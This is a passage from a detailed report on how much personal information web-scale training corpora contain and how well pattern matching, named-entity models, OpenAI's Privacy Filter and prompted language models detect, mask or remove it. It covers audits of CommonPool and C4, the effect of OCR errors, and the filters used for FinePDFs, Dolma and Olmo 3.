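To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random samples. Rekognition found a face in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The researchers looked at all of these and found that 854 showed human faces, 357 were drawings and 234 were false alarms.

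As with the résumés, applying the sample rate of 854 in 100,000 to 12.8 billion gives about 109 million images, with a range of 100 to 119 million after the correction. This is again a minimum, because Rekognition misses faces too. Most of the missed faces in the 854 images were under 400 square pixels (20 by 20), so many would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the images came with a name, and 48 showed a young child.

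CommonPool's curators measured their detector's recall at 90.5% before release, but at this scale it still missed a hundred million images. A text filter with high recall can also miss a lot of personal information in a corpus this large. Auditors can test one in the same way, by taking a random sample of what it let through and checking it for personal information with a more accurate method.

### An earlier audit of text: C4 and the Pile

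*Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023), the best-known audit of text corpora, examined C4, with 365 million web pages, and the Pile, with 211 million documents from 22 sources. Developers widely used both datasets at the time.

They first sorted personal information into six classes:

- characteristics from birth, such as nationality
- statuses acquired in life, such as immunisation
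- membership of social groups, such as a team or university
- strings of characters, such as email addresses and card numbers
- records, such as health files
- details of a situation, such as a date or a location

They also defined four levels of risk. Information is low risk if it applies to a large group, and medium risk if it applies to a small group and isn't sensitive. It is high risk if it identifies one person or reveals something sensitive about a small group. It is extreme risk if it identifies one person and reveals something sensitive about them. On this scale, "worked at the Coldwell cannery" might be medium risk, Pell's name and address high, and the whole letter extreme.

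The audit covered only names and character strings, because software has some chance of finding them. Subramani and colleagues ran two detectors over both corpora: Presidio, which combines patterns with trained models, and a set of regular expressions, which are search patterns for text in a given format. Their results often differed widely. In the Pile, Presidio found 7,601 international bank account numbers (IBANs), while the regular expressions found 1.6 million.

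To compare the detectors' accuracy, the researchers checked a random sample of 200 hits in C4 for each detector and type of identifier. They did the checking themselves to avoid showing the data to crowdworkers. Multiplying a detector's total hits by the share of sampled hits that were correct gives an estimate of how many real identifiers it found.

| Type, in C4 | Presidio: hits | Correct | Estimated real | Regular expressions: hits | Correct | Estimated real |
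|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 19,592,273 | 95.5% | 18.7 million | 22,349,098 | 67.5% | 15.1 million |
| Email address | 9,056,833 | 99.0% | 9.0 million | 8,707,343 | 74.5% | 6.5 million |
| IP address | 1,890,090 | 26.0% | 491,000 | 1,425,070 | 38.5% | 549,000 |
| IBAN | 4,777 | 98.5% | 4,700 | 53,806 | 7.5% | 4,000 |
| Credit card number | 61,405 | 2.5% | 1,500 | 344,771 | 0.5% | 1,700 |
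| US Social Security number | 2,352,339 | 0% | 0 | 5,344,044 | 0% | 0 |

This correction removes most of the disagreement. The regular expressions flagged eleven times as many IBANs in C4 as Presidio did, but nearly all the extra hits were false positives such as book numbers and article codes. Presidio also made errors, such as labelling a single colon as an IP address.

The corrected figures for the rare types are still uncertain. The estimate of 1,700 credit card numbers rests on one correct hit in a sample of 200. None of the 200 sampled hits for Social Security numbers was correct, but if 1.5% of all the hits were real, a sample of that size would still contain no real ones about 5% of the time. For Presidio's 2.35 million hits, 1.5% would be about 35,000 real numbers. The researchers did come across real Social Security numbers in C4, on a web page that listed them with the names and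 locations of the dead people they belonged to.

They also read the 100 documents with the most hits in C4. Of these, 31 were lists of mobile phone numbers with the owners' names, 8 were American voter lists with addresses, and 5 were logs of bank transactions. About 98% of the documents with hits had six or fewer, so a random sample would probably have missed these lists.

Checking a detector's hits measures precision but not recall. Measuring recall requires someone to read whole documents and mark all the personal information, including what no detector flagged, which Subramani and colleagues did not do. Recall is still hard to measure with newer detectors. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) used a detection model from OpenAI and eight patterns for login credentials to search its dataset of about 94,000 web-scraping records for personal information. It acknowledges that one of its counts is too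 low, because its script drops any pattern hit inside text that the model has already flagged.

### Is it enough that the data was public?

Everything in these sets was on the open web when a crawler found it. The GDPR covers personal data even if it is public, but the privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption can't cover a scraped dataset as a whole.

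Their argument relies on the wording of the two laws. To exempt information because the person published it, a company needs a reasonable basis to believe that the person did so lawfully. California's exemption also does not cover information the person shared with a restricted audience. A crawler that collects billions of items does not check who posted them or for whom, so the company has no basis for that belief. These facts are often impossible to establish afterwards. One site that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million samples, now shows a login page, and Hong and colleagues could not tell whether the page was already there when the crawler visited.

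Files can also stay accessible by accident. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of services that collect and publish web links, found invoices and other documents that people could still open in archived form after their intended use had ended.

The best reply to Hong and colleagues starts from points they concede. Both laws exempt government records, widely distributed media and whatever people have made public themselves, and some of CommonPool fits that description. California's law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it probably never covered the academics who compiled the set. Because the test is applied case by case, any particular image may be exempt. Hong and colleagues want legislators to explicitly exclude indiscriminately scraped data from these exemptions, which suggests the present wording can be read either way.

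The résumés also support the reply. The 168 people were included because some of the same details were already on a public profile or in the news, and people who post résumés usually want strangers to read them.

This reply is convincing for an applicant's own job history. It is much weaker for the children's birth dates and the referees' phone numbers, since the children and referees published nothing. Nor did the people described in many scanned documents, such as Pell's letter and the tobacco companies' personnel files. Larson and Leach point out that the people in the tobacco papers never consented to this use and that nobody can now get their consent. A company could still argue that a public archive counts as widely distributed media, but Hong and colleagues read that exemption narrowly, as meant for journalism and deliberately public communications.

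### No audit of a PDF corpus

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for FinePDFs or any other web-scale PDF corpus. *EngGPT2* mentions that people can use an opt-out form to ask for their information to be removed from FinePDFs, but they would first have to know that the corpus contains it.

The nearest substitute is the set of 500 business pages that Vijaya Kumar and colleagues marked up to test detectors. It contains 229 invoices, 90 emails, 62 letters, 47 file pages, 39 forms and 33 other pages. Because the researchers chose sources rich in such documents, the set can be used to find what a detector misses on an invoice, but not to estimate how many PDFs on the web are invoices.

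The rates from the other audits don't apply to corpora of scanned documents either. Confirmed résumés make up about one in 76,000 images in CommonPool, but most images on the web are not documents, and C4 consists of web pages.

A basic audit would not be expensive. Hugging Face labelled 1,620 PDFs by hand to decide which ones needed OCR. Suppose someone read 2,000 random documents from FinePDFs and found a home address or birth date in 80 of them, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 3.1% to 4.9%, or 15 to 23 million of the corpus's 475 million documents. Rarer details would also require a search of the corpus. If one document in 10,000 contained a Social Security number, the corpus would have about 47,500 such documents, but a sample of 2,000 would have an 82% chance of containing none.

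Without such a sample, anyone estimating how many people's details are in a PDF corpus has to assume a rate that nobody has measured.

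## How software finds and removes personal information in text

Corpus builders leave the search for personal information to software. The methods range from patterns that cost almost nothing to run to large language models that are slow and expensive at this scale. Here is an invented note from an insurer's claims file, as OCR might transcribe it on a good day:

> Claimant Ines Corvell, born 14 June 1951, of 8 Weir Lane, Ansterfield. Write to i.corvell@ansterfield.example or ring 555-0167. Renewal of policy TM-318802 charged to card 4000 1234 5678 9017. She fell on the steps of the Edwin Marl Library.

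Edwin Marl, also invented, is a Victorian novelist. A filter should ideally remove Corvell's details and leave his name alone.

### Pattern matching and checksums

A simple regular expression for email addresses is

```
[\w.+-]+@[\w.-]+\.\w+
```

`\w` stands for any letter, digit or underscore, and a plus sign after an item means "one or more". The pattern matches a run of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, followed by an @, another run, a dot and a final run. In the note it matches only Corvell's email address.

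Patterns run quickly on ordinary processors, but someone has to think of each format in advance, and names have no fixed format. A phone pattern that expects ten digits misses 555-0167, which lacks an area code, as many numbers in old letters do. A general-purpose tool is unlikely to have a pattern for TM-318802, though anyone who knows the insurer's numbering could easily write one.

Long numbers need a further test, because many of them are order numbers or article codes. Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the whole number passes the Luhn checksum. To check this, software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

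```
card number      4 0 0 0   1 2 3 4   5 6 7 8   9 0 1 7
after doubling   8 0 0 0   2 2 6 4   1 6 5 8   9 0 2 7
```

The second row adds up to 60, so Corvell's number passes. One in ten random numbers also passes, so a corpus of billions of pages will still produce many false alarms. Detectors therefore look at the surrounding words too. PDF Tools' *Pattern recognizers* describes a commercial product in which nearby words can raise a match's confidence score. A failed checksum either rejects the match or lowers its score, depending on a setting.

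### Named-entity recognition

Software needs a model that uses context to find names. Named-entity recognition assigns a label to every word, such as "start of a person's name", "continuation of a person's name" or "none of these". The model learns from sentences in which people have marked the names. It can then label "Ines Corvell" as a person, even if that name did not appear in those sentences, because the words are capitalised and come between "Claimant" and "born".

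Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool that appeared in the audits above, combines this with patterns. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, it runs recognisers over the text, each of which detects one or more types of personal information. Some use regular expressions with optional validation rules, and others use a named-entity model, by default one from the spaCy language library. For each match, a recogniser returns the type, the start and end positions, and a confidence score. Another component then adjusts the scores using nearby words. It compares single words in their dictionary form, so "policy" can serve as a clue but the phrase "policy number" cannot, unless the user writes a custom component.

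Presidio would probably find the claimant's name, the email address, the card number and the date in the Corvell note. It would need a new recogniser to find the policy number. It would probably also flag Edwin Marl, a novelist who died long ago, because a named-entity model detects people and has no separate label for historical authors.

### Models that take the list of types as input

An ordinary named-entity model can identify only the entity types in its training data. *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of the same name that takes the types as part of its input. A user can write "person, street address, insurance policy number" in plain words, and the model searches the text for those types.

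It works by comparing types with stretches of text. The list of types and the text go into the model together, and the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each type and for each stretch of up to twelve words. For a type *t* and the stretch from word *i* to word *j*, the score is

φ(i, j, t) = σ(Sᵢⱼ · qₜ),

where Sᵢⱼ is the vector for the stretch, qₜ the vector for the type, and σ a function that squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. GLiNER considers every pair that scores above 0.5 and, where candidates overlap, keeps the highest score. "TM-318802" should score well against "insurance policy number", though nobody trained the model on Tarnwick's numbering. An address of more than twelve words can't match in one piece.

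The largest of the original models has 0.3 billion parameters, and training took five hours on one graphics processor. Its training data came from passages of the Pile in which ChatGPT had marked about 13,000 types of entity. It averaged an F1 of 60.9 out of 100 on seven datasets that were not used in its training, from fields such as music and politics. The ChatGPT of the time averaged 47.5.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

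In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model built to find personal information. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the company first trained a small language model to predict the next token, then replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs labels. It also changed the model's attention, the mechanism that lets one token affect the processing of another, so that each layer uses up to 128 tokens on either side instead of only earlier text. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for any one token, so it can run on a laptop.

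Privacy Filter covers eight types of personal information: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each type has four labels: one each for the beginning, inside and end of a detail, and one for a detail that is a single token. A label for ordinary text brings the total to 33. Choosing the most probable label for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence, such as "8" labelled as the beginning of an address and "Lane" as the end, with ordinary text between them. A procedure called Viterbi decoding therefore scores whole sequences of labels and returns the best valid one. Users can adjust it to catch more details but raise more false alarms, or to raise fewer false alarms but miss more details.

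In the Corvell note, the model should find the name, birth date, address, email address, phone number and card number. It may also find the policy number, because OpenAI defines account numbers broadly. In a short test in *Privacy filter* (2026), it labelled a made-up Social Security number as an account number. It has no type for employers, organisations or accidents, so the fall on the library steps would stay in the text, and a neighbour might recognise Corvell from it.

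In its announcement, OpenAI reported an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark, with 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall. The F1 rose to 97.43% after the company corrected errors in the benchmark. These scores are calculated per token. When a detail counts as found only if the software marks its exact start and end, the F1 is 92.6% before the corrections and 94.2% after.

The corrections to the benchmark's labels mostly favoured Privacy Filter. Another OpenAI model reviewed details that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not, and classified about 10,000 of them as real personal information. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the classifications they checked. OpenAI repeated the process for details that Privacy Filter had missed, but human reviewers agreed with the reviewing model only 85% of the time, so the company did not change those labels.

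Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran an independent comparison on 32 benchmarks. The English results below are F1 scores for exact matches, without extra training.

| Test data | Presidio | GLiNER | Privacy Filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general synthetic text) | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.855 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron (general synthetic text) | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.559 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.596 | 0.420 |
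| Gretel (financial documents) | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| SPY (medical consultations) | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.702 |
| SPY (legal questions) | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.453 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter's lead is largest on AI4Privacy, which comes from the same maker as the benchmark OpenAI used. On medical text its recall was still 0.818, but its precision was only 0.324, so about two in three detections counted as wrong. Many of those may have been right because, according to OpenAI, the SPY dataset marks only details about the person asking the question. Correctly detecting a relative's details therefore counts as a false alarm.

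None of these tests used scanned pages, where results are much worse. In the tests by Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, Presidio missed on average 84% of the identifiers on a scanned page.

### Prompted language models

The most expensive method is to ask a general language model to find and remove the personal information. A current model could probably find every personal detail in the Corvell note, and the user could instruct it to leave in information about dead novelists.

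*PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of preparing such models. In fine-tuning, a model trains on pairs of original and masked texts. Instruction tuning adds a written instruction and worked examples to the training data. In retrieval, the software looks up similar texts that someone has already masked and puts them in the prompt, without any training. The test set was 1,000 held-out synthetic examples. The table gives precision and recall for masking the right text, regardless of the label.

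| Model | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned | Retrieval only | GPU time to train | Time per 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Q1 | 0.963 / 0.978 | 0.973 / 0.981 | 0.628 / 0.521 | 3 h 10 min | 1.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915 / 0.969 | 0.975 / 0.962 | 0.827 / 0.717 | 2 h 30 min | 1.6 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.429 / 0.689 | 0.942 / 0.909 | 0.751 / 0.657 | 1 h 10 min | 1.7 s |
| Mixtral | 0.940 / 0.957 | 0.937 / 0.834 | 0.803 / 0.776 | 13 h | 5.0 s |
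| GPT-4 | – | – | 0.886 / 0.900 | – | 7.9 s |

Training matters more than size here. Open models with neither training nor retrieved examples often produced no masked text. These models are now old, and newer ones probably need less training and fewer examples.

Garza and colleagues conclude that tuned language models redact text accurately and efficiently, though a much smaller named-entity model based on BERT had the highest recall in their comparison, 0.982, with a precision of 0.907. The evidence for the larger models is stronger on unfamiliar text. On Spanish text, the small model's precision fell to 0.408, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 0.981.

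A generative model also has to write out the whole text again, so it can change things that have nothing to do with privacy. Garza and colleagues give an example in which a model added a masked name to the end of "Thank you for your interest". Uppala avoided this by asking GPT-4o for a list of the personal details and then searching the original text for each one. But if the model corrects an OCR error in its list, the search won't find the misread version in the text.

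Language models are also slow. DeepSeek-Q1, the fastest model in the comparison, wrote about 102 tokens a second. At that speed, one copy working through one text at a time would need about 930 years to process the 3 trillion tokens of FinePDFs. Batching and more hardware would greatly reduce this time, but the process would still cost far more than pattern matching.

### What bad recognition does to detection

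Everything above assumes a good transcription. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) describes how traditional OCR systems typically swap, add or drop characters, or split text in the wrong places. *Enriching Historical Records* (2025) reports confusion between l, 1 and i in old Dutch documents, and a case where "Leiden" came out as "Lden".

If the OCR software reads the second digit of Corvell's card number as a letter, giving "4O00 1234 5678 9017", a pattern that matches sixteen digits will miss it, because the text now has fifteen digits and a letter. Anyone reading the text would see at once that the O should be a zero.

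Misreading one digit as another causes a different failure. If the 1 in "1234" becomes a 7, the pattern still matches, but the Luhn total rises from 60 to 63 and the checksum fails. The checksum was designed to catch typing mistakes, and it detects every single-digit error. A privacy filter that requires a valid checksum therefore misses every real card number with one misread digit. Someone who suspects a single error can narrow the true number to sixteen candidates, because exactly one change of digit at each of the sixteen positions makes the total a multiple of 10. For scanned text, lowering the score of a match that fails the checksum is therefore safer than rejecting it. A filter can also treat O as 0 and l as 1 inside strings that are mostly digits, but this causes more false alarms.

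These errors are common in personal details. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 OCR systems on 175 documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship, which contained 5,209 marked names, dates, places, organisations and identification numbers. The widely used Tesseract transcribed 49% of these details exactly, and 35% of the identification numbers. The best system, the vision-language model Qwen 3.6, got 85% of the details and 79% of the identification numbers exactly right, but took 54 seconds a page. DocTR, a traditional system, got 59% of the details exactly right and took about half a second a page.

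Many of the failures were small. When Mariño and colleagues allowed two wrong characters, DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth, largely because it had trouble with Spanish accents and the letter ñ. A reader would still recognise most of those names, but a pattern can fail to match because of a single wrong character. The researchers did not run a detector on the transcriptions, so their figures don't show how many details a filter would miss.

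OpenAI tested Privacy Filter, a neural detector, on deliberately awkward formats. Its recall was still 0.907 when look-alike symbols replaced some of the characters, but fell to 0.631 with odd spacing. With line breaks inside the personal details, recall was 0.812 and precision only 0.453. In one example, Privacy Filter labelled parts of a web address split over several lines as two separate personal names and missed the rest. The email pattern above fails if OCR output breaks Corvell's address after "ansterf-", because it finds no dot before the end of the line.

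Tables separate values from their headings, as the forms in the tobacco papers did. If a page lists thirty claimants, the last row can be hundreds of tokens away from the headings. *WEBPII* (Zhao, 2026) notes that detectors that work on extracted text miss the visual context connecting a value to its heading.

To measure how much the missing heading matters, OpenAI generated about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions: a label before the personal detail ("This is my home landline number"), a label after it, or no label. Privacy Filter's recall was as follows.

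| Type | Label before | Label after | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Private date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

The last column of this table essentially represents birth dates in table cells, and the model misses nearly four out of five of them. Even when an address has a label in front of it, the model finds it less than half the time. A model with 98% recall on a benchmark of complete sentences can therefore still miss most of the dates and addresses in a badly extracted form.

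### Masking, replacing or removing

After a detector finds personal information, the corpus builder must decide what to do with it. If the next line of the file is "Mrs Corvell's son Tobias drove her home", the detector might find "Corvell" but miss "Tobias".

**Masking** replaces a detected name with a placeholder, as in "Mrs [NAME]'s son Tobias drove her home." The sentence remains readable and contains nothing false. But a model trained on many such documents may learn to write placeholders. Masking also makes the name Tobias conspicuous, because a reader can see that the text was filtered and that the filter missed it.

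How much masking reduces the usefulness of a text depends on what the text is for. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the task was to train a name detector. The detector scored an F1 of 0.000 when trained on masked text, which no longer contained any names, and 0.506 when trained on text with random invented values. That experiment used only 160 training documents. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, trained a model to extract medical information from clinical notes and found almost no difference. It scored 0.723 with the original text, 0.730 with masks, and between 0.720 and 0.723 with invented values. A general language model needs to learn how names are used in sentences, so masking probably harms it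 somewhat, though much less than it harmed the name detector.

**Synthetic replacement** swaps the details the software detects for invented ones, giving "Mrs Venn's son Tobias drove her home." Tobias is a real name the software missed, but it now looks like another invented one. Medical researchers call this "hiding in plain sight", and a grant summary on KP Researcher Profiles describes it as a way to conceal the details that detection inevitably misses. The method also introduces false statements, since a made-up birth date can contradict the age given elsewhere, and an invented name may belong to a real person.

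The protection also depends on how the software picks replacement names. Most tools replace a name consistently, so that every "Corvell" in a document becomes "Venn". If the detector misses one "Corvell" out of forty, the document contains 39 Venns and one Corvell, and a reader can guess which is real. Such misses are hard to avoid in long records. In the hospital records that Osborne and colleagues studied, the median document had 224 identifiers that could each reveal a patient. Even if a detector misses only one identifier in a thousand, the chance of at least one miss in such a document is 1 − 0.999²²⁴, or about 20%.

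Osborne and colleagues therefore let the invented name change within the document. At each mention, their program keeps the previous name or draws a new one, with equal probability. A document might then contain Venn, Venn, Holt, Pryce, Pryce and one Corvell, which no longer stands out. With one miss per thousand, this method reduced the share of documents that leaked from 27.1% with consistent replacement to 0.1%.

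Those percentages come from a simulation that counts a leak only if the missed real values outnumber the most repeated invented one. Osborne and colleagues mention that an attacker could instead run a similar detector over the released text and study what it misses, and they cite earlier work suggesting that machine learning could expose two-thirds of the leaked details. The invented names also come from Faker, whose lists are public, so a name on none of the lists is probably real. A 2025 review, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, puts the chance of recognising a true leak close to zero, but it relies on two studies, including one in which clinicians looked through their own altered records. The argument therefore seems sound for a casual reader but doubtful for an attacker with software.

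Changing names creates another problem for a training corpus. If Mrs Venn becomes Mrs Holt and then Mrs Pryce in the same letter, a model trained on it learns that people's names change partway through a text. The extraction tests would barely have detected this.

**Document removal** deletes the entire claims file, including all mention of Tobias. It is the only one of these actions that also removes contextual identifiers, such as the fall on the library steps. It protects people whose details the detector missed, as long as the detector found something else in the same document. It leaves in place any document in which the detector found nothing, including copies in which OCR garbled the only detail detected in the first copy.

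Deleting the whole document is also the most wasteful response to a false alarm, especially when the document is long. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 words, and a single alarm is enough to delete a document. A median FinePDFs document of 5,300 characters, or roughly 900 words, would have about a 9% chance of being wrongly deleted. For a document of 68,000 characters, a length that 5% of the documents exceed, the chance would be about two in three. A builder who deletes documents would therefore need a threshold above one hit.

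### False alarms about public people

Much of what a language model should learn is about named people. A filter that masks every name would remove the novelists from a history of the novel and the judges from a court report. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to mask only private people and leave public information in place, but acknowledges that the filter can also redact public figures and places when the context is ambiguous.

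It is hard for software to tell from the text alone whether a name belongs to a public figure or a private person. "Edwin Marl Library" suggests that Marl was notable, but "Marl wrote to the council in 1871" gives no such clue. A mayor from 1950 held public office but may be unknown outside one town, and could share a name with a living private citizen. OpenAI has tuned an internal version of its detection software to separate private from public details of the same type, such as a home address from an official state residence.

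Dates and numbers raise the same problem. In a sample business email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masked a product launch date as a private date and a project file number as an account number. OpenAI defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, and a launch date does not. If the filter treats historical documents the same way, it will delete many harmless dates.

In the comparison by Garza and colleagues, a model masked "Quantum Bistro", a restaurant, as an organisation. Such errors do more harm when the software replaces names instead of masking them, because masking leaves only a small gap in the text, while replacement makes the text wrong. If the filter replaces the novelist Edwin Marl's name with an invented one, the corpus will credit his novels to a person who never existed.

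### Outside English

Performance usually drops in languages other than English, most sharply in those that use a different script. The English-based version of the first GLiNER scored an F1 of 42.4 out of 100 on English text and 0.89 on Bengali. A multilingual version scored 41.7 on English and 25.9 on Bengali. In Italian, the small named-entity model that Garza and colleagues tested had a precision of 0.301, so about seven out of ten things it masked were not personal information.

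The evidence on how well Privacy Filter works in languages other than English conflicts. On OpenAI's synthetic examples, its F1 score was 0.895 in Russian and 0.878 in Arabic. Uppala tested how well it detects names in encyclopaedic and news text and found scores of 0.027 for Ukrainian and 0.038 for Persian, which uses the Arabic script. Part of the gap comes from the test, because encyclopaedias mostly mention public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to ignore. Even its English score on the same benchmark was only 0.397. But this can't explain why the Ukrainian score was about a fifteenth of the English one. Another OpenAI test, which put a label before each detail, showed a smaller drop, with recall of 0.956 in English and between 0.715 and 0.821 in eleven other languages.

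Results are better in Western European languages. In customer-support messages, Privacy Filter did slightly better in French, German and Spanish than in English, while Presidio's score fell from 0.430 in English to 0.366 in Spanish. Uppala also found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, outperformed Privacy Filter in all three languages after training on 100 labelled examples. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala gave it credit for any overlap with the right answer but required exact matches from Privacy Filter. Still, someone who reads the language could label 100 examples in a day or two. These tests cover about two dozen languages, while FinePDFs contains 1,733.

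## What corpus builders filtered, by their own accounts

Hugging Face searched FinePDFs for two types of personal information, email addresses and IP addresses. The Allen Institute for AI used language models to judge the PDFs for Olmo 3 and dropped whole documents based on their judgments. Harvard's library project released almost a million scanned books without describing any privacy filter. The builders' own accounts are the only evidence for most of these choices. Builders report what a filter looked for and sometimes how much it removed, but almost never how much it missed.

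### An email filter for old paper

Hugging Face says it "made no changes" to the privacy step from its earlier corpora of web pages, which removes email and IP addresses. It describes the step in one sentence and reports no test of it on PDFs. It changed almost every other step for PDFs. It compared seven programs for direct extraction, reset its language detection using 20,000 samples per language, and raised the number of hash buckets for deduplication from 14 to 32 because PDFs are longer.

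The rule suits web pages better than paper. Forum posts and contact pages contain many email addresses, and server logs contain IP addresses. But few offices used email before the 1990s, and letters rarely contain IP addresses, so the rule would replace almost nothing in scans of older paper. In the note from Ines Corvell's claims file, it would replace her email address but leave her name, birth date, street address, phone number, policy number and card number. It would also leave Social Security numbers, passport numbers, diagnoses and family details in any document that contained them.

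Hugging Face's spam filter gave a rough signal of which documents were private, because it scores forms 1 out of 5 and letters 2. But Hugging Face dropped only documents that scored below 1, which made up 13.8% of the total in its experiments. A cut-off of 3 would remove most letters and forms, but also meeting reports, manuals and a lot of harmless narrative. The highest cut-off Hugging Face tried on this scale, 3.5, removed 87.7% of the documents.

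The ratings also cover only part of a long document. The model scores the first 2,048 tokens and, if the document exceeds 10,000 characters, the last 2,048 as well. The document then receives the higher score. A folder of private letters with a scholarly introduction could therefore score well.

### Counting matches

*Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier Allen Institute corpus that was filtered for personal information without a language model. The software uses regular expressions to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in web pages. It replaces each match with a placeholder if a page has five or fewer, and drops the whole page if it has six or more, because pages full of contact details are more likely to expose other kinds of personal information too.

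Across 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, 0.02% of documents fell under the masking rule and 0.001% under the removal rule. These shares look very low compared with the audit of C4 by Subramani and colleagues, whose figures imply about 28 million real phone numbers and email addresses in 365 million web pages. If only 0.021% of those pages contained any, each affected page would average about 360, yet 98% of the documents with hits had six or fewer. Either Dolma's patterns caught much less, or its pages had lost most of their contact details before this step.

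A fixed limit would work badly on PDFs. Conference proceedings with an author's email address on every paper would exceed the limit of six within a few dozen pages. Dorothy Pell's letter has one phone number, so the software would mask the number and keep the rest of the letter, including her name, address and injury.

### Judging the type of document

For Olmo 3's PDFs, the institute replaced counting with a judgement about each document. The pool was already less risky than a general crawl, because the crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. According to *Olmo 3*, the institute wanted to remove documents with details that are sensitive by themselves, such as government ID numbers and login information, and documents that link biographical, medical, location, employment or educational information to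 a particular person.

Taken literally, this would remove a large part of an academic collection, because research papers give their authors' names and employers. *Olmo 3* gives the example of a conference paper and a bank statement that contain the same name and employer. The researcher published the paper for strangers to read, so deleting it would protect nobody, whereas the bank sent the statement to one customer. The institute's rule therefore depends on whether documents of that type are "intended for public dissemination". Human annotators helped determine which types are not, and which personal details the filter should consider.

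The filter has three steps:

1. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, reads the first page. It reports whether the page contains sensitive standalone details or links sensitive information to a person.
2. The smaller Gemma 3 4B reads the first 5,000 characters and returns a set of flags that describe the type of document.
3. Fixed rules combine the two results. A document with personal information stays if people normally publish documents of that type, and otherwise the whole document goes.

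This removed 4.9% of 156 million documents, or about 7.6 million, and left 148 million.

Pell's letter would probably be among those removed, because its first page gives her name, address and injury, and an insurer's letter to a claimant is clearly private. Removing the whole letter would also remove the date and place of the accident, which FinePDFs' and Dolma's filters would both leave in.

### A medical record on page 30

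In an invented example, the town council in Ansterfield scanned a 40-page inquiry report on a bakery fire and put the PDF online. The first page has only the title, the date and the council's crest. Pages 2 to 29 describe the building and the fire brigade's work. An appendix starting on page 30 opens with the hospital record of Lena Orrick, a baker, which includes her date of birth, her burns and an earlier psychiatric admission.

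The larger Gemma model processes the title page and detects no personal information. At about 2,500 characters a page, the smaller model's input ends somewhere on page 3, and the model labels the file a public report. The rules keep the file, and because the pipeline described in *Olmo 3* masks nothing inside the documents it keeps, Orrick's hospital record enters the corpus unchanged.

Reading all 40 pages might not protect her either. Even if the larger model had found the record and reported it, the file would still be an official report, and the rules keep official reports that contain personal information. The council published a private document inside a public one, so a filter would have to classify each page, or each run of pages, and drop only the appendix. If the hospital record came first in the file, the institute's filter would probably delete the whole report, including 28 harmless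 pages on the building and the fire brigade.

The 5,000-character limit matters little for short documents, because the smaller model would read nearly all of a median FinePDFs document. But Olmo 3's PDF collection includes more than 22.3 million documents of over 8,000 tokens. At roughly four characters a token, the smaller model read less than a sixth of each. The developers particularly value these long documents, which the filter checks least thoroughly, and use them in a separate training stage to teach Olmo 3 to handle long inputs.

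Scanned folders are even harder to filter than the bakery report. Each page may be a letter from a different person, and the first page is often just a cover sheet. If the larger model detects no personal information on the cover sheet, the rules do not call for removing the file, even if the smaller model classifies the next few pages as private correspondence.

So little was read probably because of cost, but this is not a very convincing defence. Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026), in *The olmOCR Project*, report that the institute ran its OCR system on more than 100 million PDFs for Olmo 3. The system processes every page with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which the institute estimates costs less than $200 per million pages. Running a 4-billion-parameter model on the finished text, with an output of only a few words, would probably cost less than the transcription did.

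*Olmo 3* reports the share of documents removed but gives no error rate for the filter. Assuming every removal was correct, about 840,000 documents that should have been removed are still in the pool if the filter caught 90% of them, and 7.6 million if it caught half. Checking a few thousand retained documents by hand, in full, would show which figure is closer.

Later filters unrelated to privacy removed another 40 million documents. They dropped files that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, as well as some remaining non-English documents. They probably removed some bank statements and staff lists, but also many harmless tables of measurements.

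### Details that count only beside a name

*Olmo 3* refers readers to the olmOCR paper for a fuller account of its filter. Poznanski, Rangapur and colleagues include a related prompt in an appendix to the later version of that paper, *Unlocking Trillions of Tokens in PDFs with Vision Language Models*. They used the prompt to clean olmOCR-mix-0225, the 258,641 pages on which they trained the OCR model. The institute has released this dataset publicly, so a private page in it would be exposed even if no model memorised it.

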